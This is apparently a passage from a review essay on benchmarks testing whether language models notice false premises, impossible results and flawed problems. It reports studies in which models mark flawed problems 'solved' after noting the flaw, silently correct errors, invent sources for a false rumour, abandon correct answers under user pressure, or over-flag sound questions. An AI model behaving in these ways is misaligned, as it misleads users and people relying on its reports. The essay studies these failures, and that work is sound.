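The questions in those tests named everything the model had to compare. In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) made models find the relevant item themselves. They used an image model to insert objects from after 1930, such as helicopters and golf carts, into 1,600 photographs taken between 1870 and 1929. They asked each model whether the inserted object was in the picture and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period.

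Models often saw the object and accepted the date anyway. These are the shares of altered photographs that they rejected, counting only those in which they had correctly reported the object:

| Model | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% |
| People | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.8% |

Llama was among the best at detecting the objects, so missed objects explain little of its low score. The four commercial models accepted 84–99.6% of photographs in which the inserted object did belong to the period, so they were not just reacting to signs of editing.

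To find out what went wrong, Park and colleagues chose 84 difficult pairs of original and altered photographs and prompted six models to give evidence for their answers. The models mentioned the inserted object in 94% of the cases where they correctly rejected an altered scene, but in only 8.5% of the cases where they wrongly accepted one. In most of the errors, the models seem to have relied on the scene's clothes and buildings without checking the object's date.

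The researchers then added the object's name and the period when it was invented or came into wide use to the question. A pair counted as correct only if the model accepted the original photograph and rejected the altered one:

| Model | Without the date | With the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
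| Llama 3.2 11B | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| CogVLM2 19B | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The added note draws attention to the object and supplies the missing fact, so the model only has to compare two dates and respond. GPT-4o and the Gemini models could evidently do this, but the three smaller models mostly could not, so at least part of their failure was in comparing the dates or responding. Llama sometimes mentioned the object but treated it as compatible with the period, or noted the inconsistency and answered yes anyway.

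Park and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish not knowing a date from failing to use it. The results for individual objects suggest both matter. Across the 18 models tested, the average rejection rate was 60% for helicopters the models had seen and 20% for traffic cones. Few people could say when the traffic cone was invented, and it looks much less modern than a helicopter.

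### Calculations with impossible results

Some claims can be seen to be impossible only at the end of a calculation. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*. Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. The rent leaves $2,000 and the donation leaves $500, so he cannot give away $700. A typical model without built-in reasoning does the arithmetic correctly and answers that Zaid has −$200 left. It has derived the contradiction, but it doesn't compare the result with the least money a person can have.

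The problem comes from the Unreasonable Math Problems benchmark, which contains 1,129 flawed versions of ordinary maths problems. There are five kinds of flaw: missing information, impossible scenarios, false mathematical assumptions, misused units and contradictory conditions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the replies, giving 1 for identifying and explaining the flaw, 0.5 for partly doing so and 0 for missing it.

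A model might miss a flaw because the problem is too hard for it. Ma and colleagues therefore also calculated each model's score using only the problems whose original versions it could reliably solve:

| Model | Originals solved | Score on all flawed versions | Score where it could solve the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (reasoning) | 94.2% | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 0.815 | 0.824 |
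| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 0.607 | 0.624 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.8% | 0.538 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8% | 0.429 | 0.445 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 0.267 | 0.276 |

The last two columns are nearly the same for every model, so weak maths explains very little of the failure. The Qwen model with extra maths training solved slightly more of the original problems than the other Qwen model, but did much worse on the flawed ones. This fits the earlier explanation that training on problems that nearly always have an answer teaches models to complete tasks, although the two models' training may differ in other ways.

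DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.815 is hard to reconcile with its result on the Premise Critique Benchmark, where it reported only 19.6% of flaws unprompted. Part of the difference may come from the half marks, and part from Ma and colleagues using R1 itself to write the flawed problems. The two tests also use different kinds of flaws, and a negative amount of money or a missing quantity is harder to ignore than two conflicting figures.

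Reasoning models scored better, but their replies were long and repetitive. They rechecked their work far more often when a problem was flawed, and one used more than 14,000 tokens repeating the same reasoning about Zaid's salary.

Zaid's problem has the same difficulty with margins as the marathon. He could have savings or borrow $200 from a friend, so his gifts are impossible only if his salary is the only money available to him. The problem doesn't include that condition, so a reader has to decide whether a balance of −$200 is a contradiction or a debt.

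### Experiments that cannot work

Even recent models explicitly told to look for a violation struggle to judge how serious it is. In *PhysDox*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to audit plans for measuring signals from the human body. Each plan was valid, had a minor issue or had a fatal flaw that made the experiment impossible. Experts wrote and labelled the 683 plans in the main test.

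In one example, a researcher wants to record muscle activity with frequencies of up to 500 Hz by taking 500 measurements a second. The sampling theorem sets the limit:

sampling rate ≥ 2 × highest frequency

The plan therefore needs at least 1,000 measurements a second. At 500, fast signals show up in the recording as slower ones that were never there, and no later processing can correct the recording. Because the number 500 appears twice, a model may well conclude that the settings match, as the example reply in the paper does.

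In the most accurate setup, the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash about each plan three times and took a vote. This labelled 62.4% of the plans correctly, while calling every plan fatally flawed would have been right for 55.2%. The setup's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 53.0 out of 100. Always answering "fatal" scored only 23.7, because macro-F1 penalizes giving every plan the same label. A simple search for telltale words scored 43.0, though the researchers had tuned it on the answers.

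DeepSeek missed 20.2% of the fatal flaws. Liu and colleagues read all 76 misses and found that the model failed to identify the problem in 41. In the other 35, it identified the problem but treated it as less serious, for instance by calling an impossible sampling rate "suboptimal". So in nearly half of the misses, the model found the limit but misjudged how far beyond it a value becomes impossible.

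Models also tended to accept plans that looked professional. One plan described a radar system for monitoring breathing and heartbeat, with suitable hardware, filters and clinical references, but it put a 5 mm aluminium plate between the radar and the patient, which blocks the signal and makes the rest of the plan useless. Models missed implicit constraints about twice as often as they missed explicit violations of hardware limits.

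Flagging more plans as flawed was not a good remedy. In the setup where GPT-5.5 caught the most fatal flaws, it found 83.8% of them, more than any other model, but its macro-F1 was only 38.5 because it separated the other two labels poorly. On average, the models flagged flaws in about 21% of the valid plans. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 25% without reliably improving their overall scores.

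### The right direction but the wrong amount

A model can notice that an 80-minute marathon is very fast without recognizing that it is impossible. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows how a model can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. Zhang gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar physics. The models had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, use them to make predictions and then review their own work.

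In the hardest world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. A weight on a spring that starts by swinging 10 cm swings only 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because

10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7

The models made 60 numerical predictions about this world. All had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong amount. The most common mistake was to apply the 1% loss to energy, as someone trained in ordinary physics might. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so the swing would shrink by only about 0.5% a second and still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds.

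The models made no such errors in 45 predictions about a simpler world, where force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration. So they could calculate with an unfamiliar rule, but they were more likely to use a familiar one instead when the new rule had to cover springs, heat, spinning tops and orbits at once.

The models' reviews caught few of their errors. Each review took place in a fresh session, in which the model saw its earlier answers but not its reasoning. Across the three worlds, the model reported no errors in 22 of the 30 runs that contained at least one (67–83% depending on the world). Five runs per model in each world are too few to rank the models or measure the rate precisely. The results do suggest that asking a model to review its work is a weak safeguard when the original mistake came from using the wrong rule, because the model may well use the same rule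 to check it.

### Impossible or merely unlikely

Researchers disagree about whether language models represent the difference between something improbable, such as a 1:55 marathon, and something impossible, such as a 1:20 marathon. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models, which are trained only to predict text. It compared the probabilities the models gave to pairs of sentences, one describing something possible and the other something impossible.

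The models did well when the possible event was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. The hardest pairs compared an impossible event that fit the topic with a possible event that did not. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from a brake (impossible) or from an explorer (possible). No model did better than chance on these pairs, and many did worse, often rating the impossible event as more probable. Larger models did no better. In a separate family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on the hardest pairs never rose above chance during training.

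Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked at hidden states instead. They took pairs of sentences that differed in how possible the events were, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and averaged the results:

direction = average of (hidden state for the more possible event − hidden state for the less possible one)

To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence's hidden state lay along this direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as using sentence probabilities, and sometimes much better. It reliably separated pairs from the same source as the brake and explorer examples, where the probabilities were systematically misleading.

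Both findings can be true because a sentence's probability measures how likely someone is to write it, which depends only partly on whether the event could happen. The two parking-ticket sentences are identical up to the last word, so comparing them mostly means comparing the probabilities the model gives to that word. Suppose "brake" becomes 20 times as probable because the sentence is about a car, and a tenth as probable because brakes can't issue tickets. If the two words are otherwise equally likely, "brake" is still twice as probable as "explorer". The impossibility does lower the probability of "brake", but the topic raises it more. Averaging over many pairs with different topics largely removes the effect of topic and leaves a direction that tracks whether an event is possible.

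The hidden states also respond to amounts, which matters more for the marathon. Lepori and colleagues used data from a study in which people judged whether various events were possible. They fitted one statistical model to these judgements using hidden states from Gemma 2 9B, and another using Gemma's sentence probabilities. For someone who is about to stay awake for a given time, the results were:

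| Time awake | People who judged it possible | Estimate from hidden states | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

As the time awake gets longer, the estimates from sentence probability barely change. Those from the hidden states fall, but less steeply than people's judgements. People are also often unsure where the limit is. Nearly half thought that staying awake for five days was impossible, even though a student did it for 11 days in the 1960s.

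The claim "a marathon in 1 hour 20 minutes" would be a harder test than the obviously absurd "awake for 5 years", because it differs from a realistic time by a single digit. Neither study included claims of that kind. Both also focused on fairly small models, and Michaelov and colleagues tested only one type of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living thing can do.

There is some evidence that the direction can affect what a model writes. Lepori and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B complete "Someone fed the child with a". When they pushed its hidden states towards "impossible", its suggestions changed from a spoon or a bottle of milk to a new song or a video game. But the push was large, at five times the average difference between the two kinds of sentence. When a user mentions an 80-minute marathon, a weaker signal of the same kind could be present but have too little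 influence to stop the model from writing the toast.

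## What a model does after it registers a contradiction

Even if a model's hidden state represents the 80-minute marathon as impossible, the model may write the toast without mentioning the problem, or mention it and then continue as if the time were real. Continuing is sometimes right, for example if the toast is for a character in a comic novel.

### Signs of a false premise in the hidden state

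To test whether a hidden state contains such a signal, researchers need unsound questions whose wording doesn't reveal that they are unsound. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected real questions from online forums and found that 25% contained a false presupposition. For example, someone might ask why lightning never strikes the same place twice, when it often does.

For *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Benedikt Wagner gave 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE to five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner then compared several signals that might separate the two groups. The AUROC here is the chance that a signal ranks a random false-premise question as more suspect than a random sound one, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. These are the ranges across the five models:

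| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer the question correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question's premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question, without a language model | 0.59 |
| A probe trained on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| The average difference between hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

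Confidence is nearly useless for detecting false premises, because the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Asking about the premise helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B rated both kinds of question highly, with an average soundness score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones. This small gap is also why telling such a model to point out false assumptions made it challenge many sound questions.

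The hidden-state readouts did better, but the comparison favours them because Wagner trained them on labelled CREPE questions, while the models judged the premises without such training. A probe trained on a different dataset, SelfAware, scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE, only slightly better than the 0.64–0.67 that four of the five models reached when asked directly about the premise.

Probes scored 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware, but most of that high score probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from knowledge of which ones have no answer. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in subject and vocabulary. A simple classifier that used only the words of each question scored 0.87. On CREPE, where both groups come from the same Reddit forum, that classifier scored 0.59 and the probes also scored lower.

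Some signal remains on CREPE after this correction, but a filter based on it would block most sound questions. Wagner set a threshold meant to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. On the four models that met this target in a statistical test, the filter let through 7–9% of false-premise questions and only 9–25% of sound ones. All five models are small, and Wagner doesn't claim that larger ones would show the same pattern.

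### True answers that stay inside the model

A probe for false premises gives only a general warning. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for the true answer itself in Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They took 25 facts and introduced a matching falsehood in five ways:

| How the prompt introduced the falsehood | Errors in 25 questions |
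|---|---|
| Took it for granted | 18 |
| Claimed that most people agree with it | 4 |
| Attributed it to an invented source | 3 |
| Stated it as a premise | 3 |
| Used a leading question | 1 |

The model made 29 errors in 125 questions. For 25 of those errors, Davide and Collovà found the true answer among the top ten words when they read the later-middle layers with a variant of the logit lens. It was the top word in only five cases.

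One of their examples asks how many people live in "London, capital of France". If "Paris" is among the top ten words, the model has the fact it needs to correct the question. But it may not have compared Paris with London, because the word "France" could bring up Paris by itself.

The difference between the first row and the others fits the earlier finding that models do worst on presupposed claims, but the framing may not be the only cause. Davide and Collovà write that only the framing changed. Yet by their own description, the presupposed version asks about something else, such as a population, while the other versions ask for the disputed fact. A model can answer the population question without needing to name the capital.

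Their intervention is stronger evidence that the two answers compete. For each error, they found the direction *v* in the hidden state that makes the false word more likely, then removed it from the later-middle layers as the model wrote its reply:

new state = old state − (amount of the old state along *v*) × *v*

Weakening "London" in this way should make "Paris" more likely to appear. Removing the false word's direction corrected 11 of the 25 errors, but made the answer worse in three cases. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the true word's direction also corrected none, even though it changed 12 of the replies, so disturbing the model isn't enough to correct its errors.

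Davide and Collovà tried the same thing with a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones. The probe was right 77% of the time at its best layer, about a third of the way through the network, but removing its direction restored no true answers. They conclude that information a probe can read need not influence the reply. Their test is incomplete because they removed the direction only from later layers, where the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 61%. By then, the earlier signal could already have had its effect, or it could have had none. The experiment also covers only one model, and 18 of the 25 cases come from a single framing.

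### Stating the flaw and answering anyway

When a model writes that a premise is false, no lens or probe is needed to show that it registered the contradiction. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it impossible. The models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing in the prompt warned them about flaws.

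In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, but in the flawed version the gauge shows that the end moved down by 2.84 mm. Four models responded in four different ways:

- GPT-6 Astra calculated the lift, pointed out that the gauge contradicted it, and chose "cannot solve".
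- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but it ignored the gauge, solved the rest of the problem and chose "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that a lifted end could not show a downward reading, then took the reading as proof that the end had not lifted.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the gauge reading in its calculation without questioning it.

Haiku apparently never started the check, and Sonnet drew the wrong conclusion from it. Fable completed the check but didn't use the result to set the status.

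Fable's response was typical of the recent models that made mistakes. Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as solved. Older models did this less often. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 failures, and in 5 of those 8 it gave numbers for the impossible situation, such as the remaining stress in a beam that had already collapsed.

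Whether the 11 replies are failures depends on how they are used. An engineer who reads the whole reply learns about the bad gauge and gets a useful answer. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* might give such a reply full marks, since it corrects the error and then answers a sensible version of the question. But a program that reads only the status gets "solved" and a set of numbers. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part that a program would read.

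Eight of the 12 failures come from the beam problem, where it is natural to ignore a faulty gauge. Yang and Wang confirmed the repaired answers numerically, but they used other AI models to classify the replies and had no human experts check the labels.

Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain which models reject flawed problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed problems while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Models can also reject problems for reasons other than the flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

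About a day later, Yang and Wang retested four of the models with both the original prompt and a revised one. The revised prompt replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but it did not tell the models to check anything.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original status | Flawed problems rejected, new status | Valid problems solved, original status | Valid problems solved, new status |
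|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

"Cannot solve" may not be accurate when a model has found a bad gauge reading but can still do the calculation, whereas "flawed" describes the situation well. That would explain much of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures. Asking for a type of defect may have prompted the model to check for one, as well as giving it a better way to report what it found. However, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new status.

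These counts can also be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much.

A model can also name a flaw without changing its answer. *CausalT5k* (2026) tests whether models recognize bad arguments about cause and effect, such as those that ignore a third factor affecting both. On 1,000 cases, five models named the problem in 77–91%, but in roughly half of all cases their final answer did not follow from it. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw most often, in 91.2% of cases, but it both named the flaw and answered appropriately in only 41.7%. Unlike the engineering models, a model that warns about a hidden factor and still endorses the causal claim has not repaired anything. Such warnings are so common in writing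 about statistics that a model may add one without working out whether it changes the conclusion.

In other cases, the flaw appears in the model's reasoning but not in the reply. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the group's earlier work on flawed maths problems to 3,146 flawed questions, which mostly combine text and images. One question asks about part of the skull but comes with a geometric diagram. On average, fourteen models pointed out a flaw in 33.2% of the questions. Reasoning models often identified the flaw while working on the answer, then did what the user had asked without mentioning it.

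GPT-5.1 pointed out a flaw in only 31.7% of the questions, but when it did, it averaged 1.79 out of 2 for its diagnosis and 1.95 for its solution. Li and colleagues also counted silent corrections as misses, so the model may have noticed more flaws than it pointed out. This scoring is reasonable because a user who doesn't know about a correction may repeat the error elsewhere.

### Noticing false news and choosing the right answer

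*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a chatbot that answered questions with false premises correctly more often than it detected the false premise. This would be impossible if a model had to notice a false premise before it could respond correctly. The study tested six commercial chatbots with web search on questions about BBC News stories, usually less than a day old. Four of them answered more than 90% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly.

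They then changed one detail in some of the stories. In one question, the user asks what share of a political programme the White House has already started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gives a figure of 53%, but attributes it to a different organization. One option is 53%, and the correct choice is "Insufficient information to answer". The researchers recorded whether each chatbot pointed out the false detail and, separately, whether it chose the correct option:

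| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude pointed out the false detail in 78% of the questions but chose the correct option in only 46%, so it must have pointed out the detail and still chosen a wrong option in at least 32%. Grok chose correctly in 70% and pointed out the false detail in 59%, so it must have chosen correctly without pointing out the detail in at least 11%.

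Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's result to strong web search, which often led it to the right information even when it didn't recognize the trick. A simpler possibility is that a chatbot can choose "Insufficient information" because its search found no support for any other option, without noticing the mistake in the question. The same problem affected the "I do not know" option in the MultiHoax test.

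Claude's result is harder to interpret. It might choose 53% after identifying the Heritage Foundation as the wrong source, because the user probably wants that figure. In an ordinary conversation, the ideal reply would correct the source and then give the figure, but the multiple-choice format allows only one of these. Each chatbot answered 100 questions from only four days of news, so the exact rates are less informative than the gaps between the two columns.

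### When a model should set its knowledge aside

A contradiction with stored knowledge isn't always a reason to object. A physics exercise may tell students to ignore friction, and a novelist may want help with a world where people run marathons in 80 minutes. In both cases the false premise is part of the task, so repeatedly objecting to it is unhelpful. But a stipulation can look just like an error, and a reader could take Madiraju's invented $3 price for either.

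Even when the instructions are clear, models have trouble ignoring what they know. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, tested this with three open models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked each model about each fact in several wordings and kept only the facts on which it gave the same answer every time. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might give the gravity of Mars as the cause, and an absurd one a dance party.

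Contradictions made little difference when the models had to copy a sentence from the passage. When they had to answer a question from the passage alone, ignoring what they knew, they did best if the passage agreed with their knowledge, worse if it contradicted that knowledge plausibly, and worst if it was absurd. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, they made more mistakes if the passage contradicted what they knew.

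So the models' answers drew on both sources, and an instruction changed how much they relied on each without eliminating either. A passage had more influence when it gave reasons for contradicting the model's answer. In another test, the models saw two conflicting passages and had to acknowledge both answers. They were at least 10 percentage points more accurate when the passage that contradicted their knowledge was plausible.

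A preference for plausible text protects a model from absurd claims, but Sun and colleagues point out that it can cause trouble in fantasy writing and with surprising scientific results. It also gives little protection against the errors users are most likely to make, because those errors sound plausible, like a claim that an 80-year-old remembers the end of the war.

### When a false claim stays in the conversation

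Text from earlier in a conversation can have the same effect as a passage. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then contradicted the model up to four times, becoming more insistent and finally citing an authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, accepted the false answer for 300 of 313 questions.

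They saved each conversation at the moment the model gave in and tested whether the model could still produce the right answer. In a controlled comparison of 46 such cases, they told Llama to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any earlier claims. With the whole conversation in its context, Llama answered correctly in 16 cases. When they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral reply, it answered correctly in 42. Llama evidently still had the facts, but it often couldn't produce them while the false claims were in the conversation.

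Deleting the user's false claims was much less effective than starting again. In an earlier run, Dutta and colleagues deleted those claims but kept the original question and Llama's correct answer, and Llama was then right in only 23 of 46 cases. The wording of the instruction may be responsible, because the only earlier claim left to disregard was Llama's own correct answer.

This doesn't happen in every model. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false answer nearly as often as Llama, in 62 of 67 cases, but gave the correct answer in all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. Six hosted models with 20 to 120 billion parameters were together right in 79 of 87 cases with the conversation and 75 without it. A model's acceptance of a false claim therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will answer next.

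### When the model's knowledge is out of date

An implication check can also go wrong when the user is right and the stored fact is out of date. Suppose someone mentions Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to a model whose training data ends in 2024, when Justin Trudeau was prime minister. The model can retrieve Trudeau's name, compare it with Carney's and report a contradiction, which would be a false alarm. To avoid this, it would also have to consider whether the fact could have changed since its training, as the prime minister can but the year the Second World War ended can't.

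The current date causes similar trouble, because a model can't learn it from training data and has to get it from the prompt, a search or another tool. Suzgun and colleagues included the date in their questions for this reason. A model that answers as if it were still the last year in its training data may treat a user's mention of the current year as a mistake.

Web search solves much of this problem but not all of it. On questions about US and Canadian news, the chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' study were right 89–97% of the time with search and 51–61% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. Three AI judges sorted the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. In 8.2% of the errors, the chatbot had found the relevant evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the best at detecting false details, although the study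 doesn't test whether the two are connected.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false report about something they know nothing about. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 20,000 true and false claims from Chinese fact-checking sites and found that models had particular trouble with time-sensitive events and with claims from after their training data ended. In one false report, a butcher had killed 12 people over a land dispute in Jilin Province. A model replied that this was not a rumour and cited a police report and a local government statement, both of which it had invented.

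Guo and colleagues found this sort of fabrication to be the most common fault, occurring in 1,703 of 4,891 flawed explanations. The Jilin story contradicted nothing the model had stored, so checking it against stored knowledge would not have exposed it. Rejecting every unfamiliar event would have caught this rumour, but it would also have rejected every true story from the same week. Without search or a document to consult, a model could properly say only that it couldn't confirm the report.

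## Scoring missed errors and false alarms together

If every question in a test has a false premise, a model that always objects scores 100% without checking anything. A test can expose this only if it also includes sound questions and counts false alarms, which are objections to claims or questions that have nothing wrong with them.

Some of the results above look different once false alarms count too. Gemini 3 Flash rejected more than 90% of false presuppositions both in medicine and about people and places. Its rejection rate for true presuppositions was 66 percentage points lower for people and places, but only 26 points lower in medicine. When told to look for false assumptions, a small model in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* challenged 74% of false-premise questions and 57% of sound ones, an even smaller difference of 17 points.

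### The car wash question

In February 2026, a trick question about a car wash spread on social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car has to be there.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, asked 53 of them the question. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 chose walking on a single run, usually on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were.

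Opper also had a polling company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% of them chose driving. Some social media users blamed the question for being unclear, according to IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. The human result slightly supports them, although some people probably clicked without reading carefully. An IBM scientist told the magazine that the failures came mostly from small models and from models with reasoning switched off. That can't be the whole explanation, because two reasoning models also did badly in Opper's test. Sonar Reasoning Pro was right in none of its ten runs, and Kimi K2 Thinking was right in two of ten.

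A correct answer to this question is weak evidence that a model worked out where the car has to be. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right in all ten runs, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four. We can't tell from these scores whether the small model applied the constraint more reliably or just leans towards driving.

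The same doubt applies to attempts to fix the failure. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) used a structured prompt to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the question from 0% to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that such a prompt worked much less well inside a longer one. But both papers scored only a question whose answer is "drive".

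### Measuring selectivity

A team at Carnegie Mellon University proposed asking each question in two versions, one where an unstated constraint decides the answer and one without that constraint. For example, someone going to a car wash to wash their car has to drive there, but someone only picking up a gift card can walk. A model that takes the constraint into account should switch its answer from driving to walking, while one that is merely biased toward driving should answer "drive" both times.

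The team's measure uses two rates:

p_A = how often the model chooses the constrained option (here, driving) when the constraint applies

p_R = how often it chooses that same option when the constraint has been removed

The first is ordinary accuracy on one-sided tests. The second is the false-alarm rate. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always chooses driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as for a model that always chooses walking or flips a coin. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1.

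Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. Since its accuracy without the constraint is 1 − p_R,

balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A one-sided test reports p_A alone. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives the amount by which the test overstates the model's performance:

overstatement = p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2

Here 1 − p_A is the rate of missed constraints, so the overstatement is half the amount by which the false-alarm rate exceeds the miss rate. One-sided tests therefore score a model too high if it errs towards caution and too low if it errs the other way.

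### How distance competes with the constraint

The team first looked at how the constraint affects a model's immediate answer. They gave seven open models the car wash question with distances from 10 metres to 100 km, and measured how strongly each model favoured one word over the other:

score = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. For comparison, they asked about walking or driving to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed. If the constraint decided the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, both curves fell with much the same shape as the distance grew, though the car wash curve was lower.

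Qwen3-32B is a typical case. At 10 metres, it scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash. Because the scores are logarithms, it favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. The need for the car cut the odds of walking by a factor of 33, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It first favoured driving at 5 km for coffee and at 2 km for the car wash, so it still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

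Six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving even at 10 metres, but its preference also varied with distance. The team also removed or changed phrases in the question. In 20 of 21 comparisons, changing the distance moved the score more than changing the user's goal did. These effect sizes are hard to compare because replacing 100 metres with 100 km is a more drastic edit than replacing a car wash with a coffee.

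The constraint sometimes outweighed distance. When asked whether to carry a large purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance. The scores cover only answers given without written reasoning, so they don't measure how often a model would correct itself while reasoning.

### A test with 500 prompts

The team then built HOB, a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices, and ran 14 models on it ten times each. It includes 142 scenarios in which an unstated constraint applies and 141 rewrites without the constraint. The other prompts vary the strength of the misleading detail, state the constraint more or less openly, or serve as controls. The constraints are of five kinds:

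| What the constraint concerns | Example | Average accuracy when it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop has to be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is unsafe to drive | 93.3% |

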